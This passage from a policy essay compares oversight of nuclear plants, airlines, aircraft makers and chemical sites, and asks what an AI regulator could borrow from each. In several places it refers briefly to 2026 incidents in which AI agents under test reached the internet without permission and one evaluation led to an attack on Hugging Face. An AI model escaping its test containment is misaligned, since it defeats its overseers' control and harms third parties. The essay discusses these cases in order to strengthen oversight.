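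The NRC deliberately made leaving Column 4 slow. Even if every original finding has been closed, a plant stays there until it has carried out its commitments to the NRC and inspectors have confirmed this. The NRC's manual says real improvement usually takes longer than several quarters, and it lets the agency continue some extra oversight for up to two years after the plant leaves.

Palo Verde went through this under older rules. In 2026 the NRC raised the threshold for Column 4, so a reactor with one Yellow and one White finding would now stop at Column 3. It would still get extra inspections, but it would not automatically trigger an agency-wide examination of the company's management.

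Few plants have needed that treatment. During the first decade, reactors spent 80% of the time in Column 1, but one reactor at Oconee in South Carolina was outside it for more than two-thirds of the quarters, and Cooper in Nebraska for 65%. For 2025, Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts 90 of the 95 reactors in the top category and the other five in the second. That is encouraging, but it also means the matrix now distinguishes very little between most owners.

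### Owners inspecting owners

INPO tries to make those distinctions. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), INPO's own account of its work, says that every company operating or building a commercial reactor in the United States has been a member since INPO began. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant. Some are INPO's permanent staff, and others are reactor operators and engineers on loan from other companies. They watch crews handle simulated emergencies, look at maintenance and training, and judge how well managers run the plant.

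The team measures the plant against standards of excellence, which are often higher than the legal requirements. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). The chief executive gets the rating privately at the end of the visit, sometimes with subjective comments that INPO leaves out of the written report. For example, a team can tell the executive that the managers seem complacent before there is a violation that would justify NRC action.

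INPO does not publish the ratings, but Rees describes an annual meeting at which the chief executives saw how each other's plants had scored. A poor rating embarrassed a chief executive in front of the others and worried them, because an accident at the worst plant could lead to new rules or shutdowns for everyone. This is why Rees calls the owners hostages of each other.

If a company does not respond, INPO can go to its chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. As of 2007, it had never needed to suspend a member. Suspension would make it harder to get insurance, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a collective insurer that plant owners belong to, can read INPO's reports and checks them for anything that affects whether a member is insurable.

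Some of INPO's findings can reach the government. INPO encourages plants to let the NRC read their evaluations on site, and if INPO learns of a defect that the law requires the owner to report, it must make sure that someone reports it.

The arrangement is fairly cheap. INPO had a budget of $81.6 million in 2007, or about $3 million per member, and around 360 staff, including people on loan. Owners also lent it more than 600 employees for short assignments in 2006. These employees returned with knowledge of how another company did the same job, which may be as valuable as the written report.

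#### Peach Bottom

Peer pressure failed for years at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. According to Rees, INPO repeatedly criticised the plant during the 1980s, and the company promised improvements that did not last. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room.

INPO became much more forceful after the order. It told the company's leaders that their recovery plan was inadequate and that the problem lay in management as well as in the control room. The chairman and the president both left in 1988. INPO could criticize top managers in ways that a federal agency would find hard to put in an enforcement order, and the other chief executives backed it. But by then the shutdown was costing Philadelphia Electric a great deal of money. The case is good evidence that peer review can make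 a regulator's action more effective, but it provides little evidence that peer review can work without such action.

### Did oversight make reactors safer?

American reactors have become far more reliable since Three Mile Island. INPO reports that in the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output (its capacity factor) and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median capacity factor was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Radiation doses and industrial accidents among staff had both fallen by a factor of seven.

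These improvements are large, but it is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every owner joined, so there are no similar American plants outside INPO to compare. During the same years, the NRC tightened its rules, equipment got better, operators gained experience, and bigger companies bought plants from small ones. Capacity factor is also an imperfect measure of safety, since an owner could in principle raise it by putting off maintenance.

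In 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to model INPO's effect. According to Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, they found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A model like this can show how peer review might produce these gains, but without a comparison group, the result depends on what the researchers assumed would have happened without INPO.

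After states deregulated their electricity markets, utilities sold nearly half of American reactors to independent power companies, which kept the profit from any extra electricity they produced. Some people feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares changes in safety at the plants that were sold with changes over the same period at the plants that were not. The plants under new owners produced more electricity, and their safety record improved.

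Both groups in her study belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC, so the study does not show what either body achieved. It suggests that a profit motive need not damage safety when strong oversight is in place. Reactor economics also favor safety, because an emergency shutdown stops the plant from earning money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

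INPO and the NRC also depend on each other, which makes their effects even harder to separate. INPO runs the system that collects operating data for the NRC's oversight, and the NRC relies on an INPO-supported board to accredit training programmes. INPO relies on the NRC in turn, because a chief executive who ignores INPO knows that the NRC could step in. Estimating their contributions separately and adding them up would be misleading if each works better because of the other.

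### Davis-Besse: both missed it

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water.

The damage had taken years to develop, and in that time INPO's teams had visited the plant. The NRC had resident inspectors there and had placed the plant in Column 1. In late 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in reactors of this type and wanted plants to shut down and look for them by the end of the year, but it let Davis-Besse run until February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the cost to the owner of an early shutdown had influenced that decision. The owner had also misled the NRC about the condition of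 the lid and its past inspections, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

Davis-Besse looked like a good plant by the usual measures because it was running reliably. Its managers had put production ahead of finding out where the acid was coming from. INPO called the event a defining moment for the industry and blamed too little attention to safety culture, meaning whether managers and staff put safety first. It asked every plant to discuss the case with its managers and to investigate any abnormal condition that staff could not readily explain. The NRC later added safety culture to its own process.

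A second overseer adds less protection if it relies on the same favorable indicators and owner's paperwork as the first. At Davis-Besse, a closer inspection of the reactor lid would have been more useful than another assessment of the company.

### Responsible Care: self-regulation without sanctions

The chemical industry also had a disaster that damaged every company's reputation. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the main American trade association started Responsible Care, a programme that required every member company to promise to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with the public. For many years, though, no outsider checked whether companies did so, and the association did not expel those that ignored the codes.

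*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members.

The study is hard to reconcile with the idea that a shared reputation and a written code are enough. It does not prove that joining made companies dirtier, since members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. King and Lenox thought poor performers could use membership as cover, because the public could not tell a company that followed the codes from one that had only signed them. The association began to require certification by outside auditors in the 2000s.

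INPO's members also shared a reputation and a set of standards. Unlike Responsible Care, INPO sent people to check plants, told each chief executive how his plant compared with others, and could affect the plant's insurance. It had the backing of an agency that could close the plant.

### Fewer inspections and new companies in 2026

On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted to reduce inspections at existing plants, which will keep their resident inspectors. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the total cut in baseline hours at 38%, including changes made in 2025 and changes to security inspections. If the cut is from the 2,012 hours that Crowell gives, about 1,250 hours a year would remain at each site.

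Some cuts are much deeper than the average. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that engineering inspections had taken 280 hours a year. The staff proposed a 175-hour inspection every year, but the commissioners decided to hold it only every three years. If the inspection still takes 175 hours, that averages about 58 hours a year, a cut of nearly 80%. Crowell had called an annual engineering inspection essential.

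The commissioners also cut back the team inspection that checks whether an owner finds and fixes its own problems, from every two years to every three and from four inspectors to two. The staff had wanted to abolish it as a separate inspection, even though the procedure it belongs to produces more findings than any other. The NRC has been testing plant security with mock attacks, but after the current three-year cycle it will instead watch a single exercise that the owner runs.

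The case for these cuts is that many inspections find almost nothing. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, said that owners had largely taken control of security, radiation protection and emergency planning, and that inspecting these areas brought little safety benefit (Nilsen 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). The record of recent years partly supports him. It is wasteful to spend thousands of hours confirming good performance, and the NRC can add hours again if a plant declines.

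An inspection that finds nothing may still improve safety, because staff keep things in order when they know somebody will look. Crowell cites a saying among NRC inspectors, "expect what you inspect". The NRC could have cut inspection hours at some plants before others and compared the results, as randomised studies of inspection in other industries have done. Instead, it will review the new engineering inspections after two years, when every plant will have switched to them and none will be left for comparison.

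Another change will make a gradual decline harder to see. The NRC will record fewer Green findings and leave more minor problems to the plant owner's system. A single Green finding matters little, but the NRC also looks for patterns among them. For example, it treats 20 or more findings involving human performance in one assessment period as a sign of a wider problem at a plant. With fewer findings recorded, a plant could have that problem without reaching 20.

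One of the year's changes by the NRC gives plant owners a reason to search for problems. A White finding no longer counts towards a plant's column if the owner identified it first, although inspectors still check the repair. Counting every problem would penalise operators for looking. AI regulators face the same difficulty, as with Anthropic's search of its old test runs. The risk of the new rule is that a plant with many serious problems stays in Column 1 because its owner is good at documenting them.

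Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, has defended the reductions partly by citing the industry's own safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That argument is reasonable for existing plants, which all belong to INPO. Crowell answered that INPO should complement independent inspection, not replace it.

The argument is weaker for the start-ups now designing small reactors. Nine companies took part in a federal pilot programme for new designs, and in April 2026 only one of them was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. INPO says it is in contact with most of the leading newcomers, and many of them are years away from running a reactor. The start-ups also want to protect their designs, so INPO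 is negotiating nondisclosure agreements before it can have detailed conversations with them, according to *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with the INPO executive.

The March cuts do not apply to these companies, because the NRC is still working out how to oversee advanced reactors. It may decide that these reactors do not need resident inspectors. A start-up with less experience than any existing owner could then have fewer people checking its work.

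### Would an INPO work for AI developers?

Nuclear power is a popular source of ideas for governing AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on it, including a group about domestic safety regulation. Critics of the comparison say that AI is a general-purpose technology, developed by private companies and hard to detect. Hatz replies that the differences can be informative, because they can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

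An "INPO for AI" would have developers lend staff to teams that examine other developers, rate them privately and press their chief executives to improve. The best argument for it is that most people who understand frontier models work for the developers. A new government agency would struggle to hire enough of them, while a peer review body could borrow them for a few weeks at a time.

The 2026 break-ins also involved failures that peers are good at spotting, such as unchecked internet connections and logs that nobody was watching. An engineer from another developer could find those in a few days, and would probably then check for them at their own company. INPO also includes suppliers, so an AI version could cover testing contractors such as Irregular.

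Several of the conditions that helped INPO are weaker in AI. AI developers bear some of the consequences of each other's failures. For example, the duties Australia planned after OpenAI's Medicare breach would also cover its competitors. But a scandal at one developer may also send its customers to another, whereas in 1979 most reactor owners had local monopolies and gained nothing from a neighbour's trouble.

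Secrecy is a related difficulty. A utility could show visitors how it maintained a pump without losing business, but an AI developer's training methods are among its most valuable assets, and the visitors would come from companies that want to copy them. The reactor start-ups, which resemble AI developers more than the old utilities do, are hesitating for this reason. A peer review could avoid some of the problem by leaving out training methods and covering only security, containment of tests, monitoring and incident handling. Permanent staff, rather than employees of rival companies, could do the most sensitive work.

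Good performance would also be harder to define for AI developers. INPO compares plants that use broadly similar technology, and it can count their shutdowns and measure their radiation doses. The NRC can estimate how much a broken valve adds to the chance of an accident, but nobody can yet do this with any confidence for a flaw in an AI model's safeguards. A visit every two years would also be far too rare for companies that release new models every few months.

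The most serious weakness of a voluntary AI body is that the worst developers could refuse to join. Every American nuclear plant owner joined INPO, which had the backing of an insurer and the NRC. An AI body might attract Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind while xAI stayed out, and DeepSeek and Alibaba would be beyond its reach. Insurance would add little pressure, because AI developers have no general duty to insure against a catastrophe. Even INPO could not fix Peach Bottom until the NRC closed the plant, and an AI body would have much less power than INPO had there, because no regulator could stop a company that ignored its peers.

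A law could supply some of what is missing by making peer review a condition of operating and requiring reviewers to report serious defects to the regulator. It could also let the regulator use the reviewers' work in place of some of its own, as the NRC does when a plant in Column 4 commissions an outside study of its safety culture. The NRC accepts the results only after its staff have checked the method and how the assessors carried it out. An AI regulator would need enough experts to do the same, so peer review could reduce the number of inspectors it has to hire but not eliminate the need for them.

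## Airlines: operating certificates, protected reporting and delegated checks

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has far more operators to watch than the NRC, which oversees 95 reactors. Besides the large airlines, about 1,850 charter and commuter companies held FAA certificates in 2024, and roughly 550 of those have only one pilot in command, according to *Safety and Industry Data Improvements for Part 135 Operations* (2024), a report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. The FAA can't keep resident inspectors at all of them, so it relies heavily on a demanding entry test, on people who report their own mistakes, and on manufacturers' employees who do some of its checking.

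### How a company becomes an airline

An airline needs a certificate for itself as well as for its aircraft. Certifying the airline is meant to keep out applicants who are "unwilling or unable" to follow the rules, according to the FAA's *Introduction to Certification*. The process has five phases, with gates that an applicant must pass before moving on.

After early meetings with FAA staff, the company files a formal application. The company must have a director of safety, a director of operations, a director of maintenance, a chief pilot and a chief inspector. The FAA uses résumés and references to check that these managers have the minimum experience, according to its *Required Management Personnel Qualification Summary Forms and Quality Audit Forms*.

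Inspectors then check the company's manuals and procedures against the regulations. They pay particular attention to its safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards and reducing the risk from them. According to FAA's *Completing the Certification Process*, the agency wants to see that the company can manage its hazards and doesn't expect it to have none.

Next, the company has to show that its procedures work in practice. Its senior executive audits the company's readiness and sends the FAA the results. Staff talk through hypothetical scenarios with the FAA's team, and the company must correct any weaknesses before flight tests begin. It may also have to demonstrate an emergency evacuation or a landing on water.

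The final step is a set of proving flights, which carry no ordinary passengers. *Aircraft proving tests*, a federal rule published in the eCFR, normally requires an airline to fly 50 hours for each type of aircraft and each kind of operation. An aircraft type that is new to a kind of operation needs at least 100 hours. The FAA can reduce the 100 hours if the crews are proficient, but it cannot waive the ten hours that must be flown at night. A major change to an aircraft's design normally requires another 50 hours.

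The FAA issues the certificate only when the company has fixed all significant problems, and it keeps checking the company's performance afterwards.

### Lighter rules and more accidents at charter companies

Airlines operate under Part 121 of the federal aviation rules, while charter and commuter companies mostly operate under Part 135, which is less strict. A Part 135 company must have three managers, unless it has only one pilot, in which case it needs none (Code of Federal Regulations, 2008, still in force). Part 135 requires 25 hours of proving flights, and only for jets and aircraft that need two pilots, according to Pilotfriend's *Aircraft proving tests*, an unofficial copy of the rule.

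| | Airlines | Charter and commuter companies |
|---|---|---|
| Required managers | 5 | 3, or none with a single pilot |
| Proving flights | usually 50 or 100 hours | 25 hours, for some aircraft |
| Safety management system | required since 2018 | FAA issued the rule in 2024; the smallest are exempt from parts of it |
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 0.18 (2001–2017) | 1.52 (charter only, 2008) |

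The charter figure comes from ISHN's *2008 aviation accident statistics provide mixed picture* and the airline figure from Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020). They suggest that charter flights had about eight times as many accidents per hour as airline flights, though the figures cover different periods. An earlier report by Congress's audit office, GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1992), put the accident rate of air taxis at about 13 times that of airlines in 1990 and early 1991.

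Scheduled commuter flights have a better safety record than charter flights. In 2011, commuter flights had 0.714 accidents per 100,000 departures, 2.3 times the scheduled airlines' rate of 0.314 (Darby 2012, *Absolute Zero*). Departures are a fairer basis for comparison than flight hours, because small operators make short flights and much of the danger is in takeoff and landing.

Part of the gap comes from the kind of flying charter companies do, not only from lighter rules. They include air ambulances that fly at night to unfamiliar places, and carriers that serve remote parts of Alaska with poor weather reporting. AVweb's *NATA* reported that when a government auditor criticised the FAA's oversight of charter flights, the industry's trade association called the comparison with airlines "apples and oranges".

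Some accidents do point to gaps in the rules, however. The NTSB identified 12 accidents, with 45 deaths, in which the operator had failed to properly control or track its flights. It concluded that licensed dispatchers, who share responsibility for a flight with the pilot, could have addressed those failures. Most airlines were already required to use dispatchers, but charter companies were not. Enforcement was also weaker for smaller operators. The GAO found that more than a quarter of air taxis had missed their required inspections in 1990.

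Nobody knows whether the smallest companies, which have the lightest duties, are also the most dangerous. The FAA doesn't estimate flight hours separately for single-pilot companies, so the NTSB could count accidents but not calculate an accident rate for each tier. An AI regulator with tiered obligations would have the same problem unless it collected data on incidents and activity levels in each tier from the start.

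### An operating certificate for AI developers

A certificate of this kind would test the developer as well as its models. This is relevant to the 2026 break-ins, which involved logs nobody was watching and warnings that never reached the right people. In an inexpensive tabletop exercise, an inspector could have told one OpenAI team that agents had reached the internet without permission, then timed how long the news took to reach someone with authority to stop the tests.

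The proving flights are harder to copy. An airline can fly empty aircraft over its real routes, which shows fairly well how it will operate with passengers. An AI developer would need tests that resemble real use without giving a dangerous model access to other people's computers. The 2026 break-ins began in tests of this kind, so the regulator would have to check the containment before allowing the test.

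The regulator would also have to decide which changes require a new test. Airlines change aircraft types every few years or decades, while AI developers release new models every few months and alter them in between. If every update required a full test, the queue would grow quickly. Even the FAA has struggled with waiting times, and it changed its procedures in January 2024 to shorten them, according to its *14 CFR Part 135 Certification Process*. A workable system for AI would certify the developer once, inspect it regularly, and require new proving tests only for large increases in capability or autonomy.

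Above all, the regulator must be able to stop a company that has no certificate from operating. This is easy to enforce on airlines because their aircraft have to land at airports. But a foreign developer can publish an open-weight model without permission, and people in the United States can download it. The regulator could still require a certificate for access to American customers and data centres. That access matters a great deal to most leading developers, but much less to a company that gives its weights away.

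### What a pilot gets for reporting a mistake

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

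The FAA set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. NASA still runs the programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA. Its analysts may call the sender for details. They then remove the names and return the identifying part of the form, which the sender keeps as proof of filing. NASA puts anonymised reports in a public database and warns the FAA and the industry about urgent hazards.

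The sender also gets some protection. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, even if it learns of the violation from someone else, though it can still record the violation. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or cases that show a lack of competence, and a pilot loses it if the FAA has found that the pilot committed another violation in the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

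Airlines also have their own Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAP). An employee's report goes to a small committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the employee's union. The members have to agree on whether to accept the report and how to respond, such as by retraining the employee or rewriting a confusing procedure. An employee whose report they accept generally avoids punishment. The committee excludes reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety. Unlike NASA, the committee knows who sent the report and can have the problem fixed at that airline.

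The FAA's voluntary disclosure programme offers companies similar protection. An airline can avoid a civil penalty if it reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation immediately and makes a lasting fix that the FAA accepts. This programme is a closer parallel for AI developers than the protection for pilots.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) uses the resulting information across the industry. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed it in the late 1990s. Its members study accidents and near misses, agree on the greatest risks and choose measures to reduce them. Since 2007 a related programme has pooled employees' reports with data from flight recorders, so analysts can find hazards that would look like isolated events at any one airline. Contributing to the pool does not excuse an airline's violations, but participants agree to limit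 the use of the data for punishment.

### How much safer did reporting make flying?

CAST aimed to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years, and reported an 83% fall by 2008. Flight Safety Foundation counts 71 fatal airline accidents in the United States from 1983 to 2000 and 23 from 2001 to 2017. The fatal accident rate fell by about 80%, to one for every 16.3 million flight hours.

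The great improvement was in fatal crashes. The total number of accidents hardly changed, from 569 in the earlier period to 564 in the later one, while airlines flew many more hours. Everyone on board survived in 94% of the accidents across both periods, and many of those involved turbulence that seriously injured someone.

It is not known how much of this came from reporting. ASRS began in 1976 and operated throughout both periods, so its existence alone cannot explain the difference between them. ASAP and CAST fit the timing better, but over the same years airlines also installed better terrain warning systems, improved their simulators and bought more reliable aircraft. CAST promoted some of these measures and may have chosen them partly because of pilots' reports, so the effects are very hard to separate.

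The number of reports doesn't show whether ASAPs make flying safer either, because an increase may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that employees have become more willing to report problems. Comparing airlines that have an ASAP with those that don't could also mislead, because a well-run airline is probably more likely to set one up and would have had fewer accidents anyway.

Reports also can't prevent accidents unless somebody acts on them. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* records no deaths on board scheduled US airlines in 2024. In January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet collided with an Army helicopter near Reagan National Airport in Washington, and Skift reported that there were no survivors. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come extremely close 85 times near that airport in just over three years. This information existed before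 the crash, but the FAA had left the helicopter route in place.

### Protected reporting for AI, and the risk of sheltering negligence

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a reporting system for AI that would include near misses. Developers would report risks, incidents and safeguards to the government, to independent experts and to each other. Details of how they train their models would go only to the government. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own, which would give it a reason to join beyond avoiding punishment.

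This resembles CAST more than ASRS, because the company decides what to send. An engineer who knows about a near miss may be unable to persuade managers to report it. An AI version of ASRS would let that engineer report directly to an outside body. The OpenAI team that saw agents on the internet in May 2026 could have used it without waiting for senior managers to understand the problem.

Such a system would also have to cover companies' internal tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended adverse event reporting mainly as a way to monitor AI after its release. The Hugging Face attack came from models under evaluation, so a system limited to released products could have missed it.

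Anonymity would be much weaker than in aviation. NASA can publish a report about a confused descent without revealing who filed it, because thousands of pilots could have. With about ten frontier developers, a description of the model or the failed safeguard could easily identify the company. The body receiving the reports might therefore have to share technical warnings with other developers and publish only brief summaries. It would also need people who understand the reports and a way to get urgent warnings to victims.

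The legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis has proposed separating AI incident reporting from liability. That would ease the fear of punishment, which can discourage developers from searching their old logs. The objection is that immunity can protect negligent developers. A developer could run badly contained tests, report each break-in promptly and never pay for the damage, while a careful competitor spent money on containment.

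Aviation's exceptions partly answer this objection. A pilot cannot use ASRS to excuse deliberate conduct or incompetence, and the five-year limit stops repeat offenders from relying on it. The FAA's decision not to fine someone also does not cancel an injured passenger's right to sue. An AI law could similarly waive the regulator's penalty for a first, inadvertent failure while leaving the victim's claim intact. It could also let the regulator penalise a company for facts it discovers independently, as the Australian parliamentary committee suggested.

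The conditions on company disclosures would have worked quite well in the 2026 cases. Anthropic searched its own records and found break-ins that no official knew about, so it could have qualified for leniency if it had also reported them to the regulator and fixed the cause. OpenAI could not have qualified for the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had already reported it to law enforcement. Because such a rule rewards a developer for finding a problem first, even a company that cares little about safety would have a reason to search, if it expects its victims or the regulator to find the problem eventually.

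Honest mistakes would still be hard to distinguish from negligence. An aviation committee can compare a pilot's conduct with detailed procedures and decades of practice, but there is much less agreement about how an AI developer should contain an agent. Until that changes, a regulator should probably promise only not to use the report itself against the company, and keep its power to punish a company that failed to take basic precautions, such as checking whether a test was connected to the internet.

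### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to make findings on its behalf. These employees know the designs well, and FAA staff can concentrate on whatever is new or especially dangerous. But since the late 2000s the largest manufacturers have managed these employees through internal units, so a Boeing engineer acting for the FAA has also answered to Boeing's managers.

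Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor activated flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Boeing originally designed MCAS to make small adjustments in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. During development, the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far each time it activated. MCAS still relied on a single sensor at a time. Key FAA officials did not learn about the change and agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training.

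The deception was only part of the failure. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's work on it. The agency had delegated much of that work, and no one at the FAA had put the separate changes together and seen that MCAS had become far more dangerous. A few dozen FAA employees oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people.

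Engineers with the relevant knowledge could protect the public by delaying an approval, but this would also delay their employer's most important product. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

The FAA also made a poor decision when it did have a warning. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA told pilots how to respond to a failure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. A second MAX crashed less than five months after the first.

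Congress changed the delegation system in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, including any later changes to them. The FAA must individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and give them a contact among its own technical staff. It must also review the assumptions behind new and critical features before delegating decisions about them. The law forbids managers from interfering with these employees and protects manufacturers' staff who report safety problems.

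These reforms did not fix Boeing quickly. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. That was a failure of manufacturing rather than design, but it led the FAA's head, Michael Whitaker, to admit that the agency had been "too hands off" and had relied too much on paperwork audits. In late February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA still feared retaliation. The FAA put more inspectors in the factories and limited production. It had taken back issuing final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and it did not let Boeing resume part of that work until September 2025.

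### Letting AI developers check themselves

An AI regulator would be tempted to delegate checks for the same reason the FAA does. A developer's employees know how to test its models and already have access to them.

The MCAS case suggests that the regulator's own staff would need, at a minimum, to be able to repeat a sample of the developer's tests and understand when a change has made earlier results obsolete. Such changes may be frequent in AI. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that a model with modest abilities can become powerful when its developer gives it tools and lasting memory, even if the model itself stays the same. An evaluation of the original model could then be as misleading as an analysis of MCAS done before Boeing expanded it.

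A developer would therefore have to report such changes, and the regulator would have to make decisions about new dangerous capabilities itself. Routine checks with clear pass criteria, such as whether a test environment has any route to the internet, are better suited to delegation. The employees who do them would need legal protection and a way to contact the regulator directly.

Delegation also works better at some developers than at others. A regulator could delegate more of the checking to a company with capable testers and a good record of reporting bad results, and do the work itself at a company without them. But the regulator has to be able to distinguish between the two. The FAA had trusted Boeing, an experienced company, for decades before discovering how little the agency knew about MCAS.

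## Chemical plants and banks: setting tiers by hazard or by size

Regulators would like to watch careless companies most closely, but carelessness is hard to measure, so most set their tiers by something they can count. Chemical regulators mainly use the quantity of dangerous material on a site, and bank regulators mainly use the size of the bank. Both methods have missed disasters. The material that exploded at a Texas fertiliser depot in 2013 was not on the main federal list of dangerous materials, and Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 before some of the rules for a bank of its size had taken effect.

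### How chemical plants get their tier

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the Risk Management Program for sites that keep more than a set quantity of a listed toxic or flammable substance. The owner works out which of three levels applies to each process, so one plant can have processes at different levels.

Program 1 is for processes that are unlikely to harm people nearby. The owner must model the worst possible release and show that it would not reach the public. Ecesis, a compliance company, says in its guide *RMP Program Levels* that most qualifying sites are small and isolated. Owners must also record recent accidents, check that local emergency services could respond, and file a short plan.

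Program 3 covers processes that fail that test and either come under the federal workplace standard for highly hazardous chemicals or belong to one of ten listed industries, such as oil refining. Program 2 covers the rest. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) sets out the basic duties, which the EPA has since revised in places. Under Program 2, owners must review hazards, write operating procedures, train staff, maintain equipment, audit their own compliance and investigate incidents. Program 3 requires a fuller hazard analysis and adds, among other things, a formal procedure for managing changes to the process. The MCAS case is a good reason for an AI regulator to require such a procedure too.

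A process is not eligible for Program 1 if an accidental release in the past five years killed or injured someone off the site or required the cleanup of a protected natural area. EPA's *Program level 1 eligibility and accident history* considers an owner who had an accident with off-site effects three years ago and has since cut its stock so far that even the worst release would no longer reach the public. The process still isn't eligible until five years after the accident.

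A process can stay in Program 1 after a release that hurts only the plant's own workers. The owner must still report the release, and EPA acknowledges in *Program 1 five-year accident history and hazard assessment differences* that such releases point to safety problems that could later harm people outside the plant. An AI regulator would have to decide whether failures inside a developer's own network, such as those involving the agents OpenAI saw on the internet in May 2026, should affect the developer's tier.

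The European Union's Seveso rules, named after an Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976, sort sites into two tiers by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold. Lower-tier sites must tell the authorities what they hold and write a policy for preventing major accidents. Upper-tier sites must also produce a detailed safety report and an emergency plan, and the authorities prepare another plan for the surrounding area. Inspectors must normally visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least every three years, according to Parltrack's *2010/0377(COD) Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances*.

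The American and European systems set different thresholds for chlorine, for example, which many waterworks use as a disinfectant. The American threshold is 2,500 pounds, about 1.1 tonnes. The current European directive sets its two tiers at 10 and 25 tonnes, the same figures as in the proposal reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2010)781* (2010).

| Chlorine on site | United States | European Union |
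|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne | No programme duties | No Seveso duties |
| 5 tonnes | Usually Program 3 | No Seveso duties |
| 15 tonnes | Usually Program 3 | Lower tier: notification, prevention policy, visit every three years |
| 30 tonnes | Usually Program 3 | Upper tier: also a safety report, emergency plans and a yearly visit |

Once the American plant is over the threshold, its level depends on who could be hurt, which other rules apply and its past accidents. More chlorine matters only because a bigger release would travel further. The European plant's duties jump at 10 and 25 tonnes of chlorine, even if nobody lives nearby. The European approach is cruder, but an inspector can check the tier by looking at the tanks, without arguing about a model of a gas cloud.

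Regulators still have to enforce the heavier duties. A European implementation report reproduced by Certifico found that 407 upper-tier sites had no external emergency plan at the end of 2014, although on average 88% of upper-tier sites had one.

### Staying below the line

An owner close to a threshold can avoid duties by keeping less material. The EPA wanted this, and describes its accident-history rules as an incentive to cut stocks. A waterworks that replaces its chlorine gas with bleach makes its neighbours safer, but a plant that keeps 9 tonnes instead of 12 and takes more frequent deliveries moves part of the danger onto the roads.

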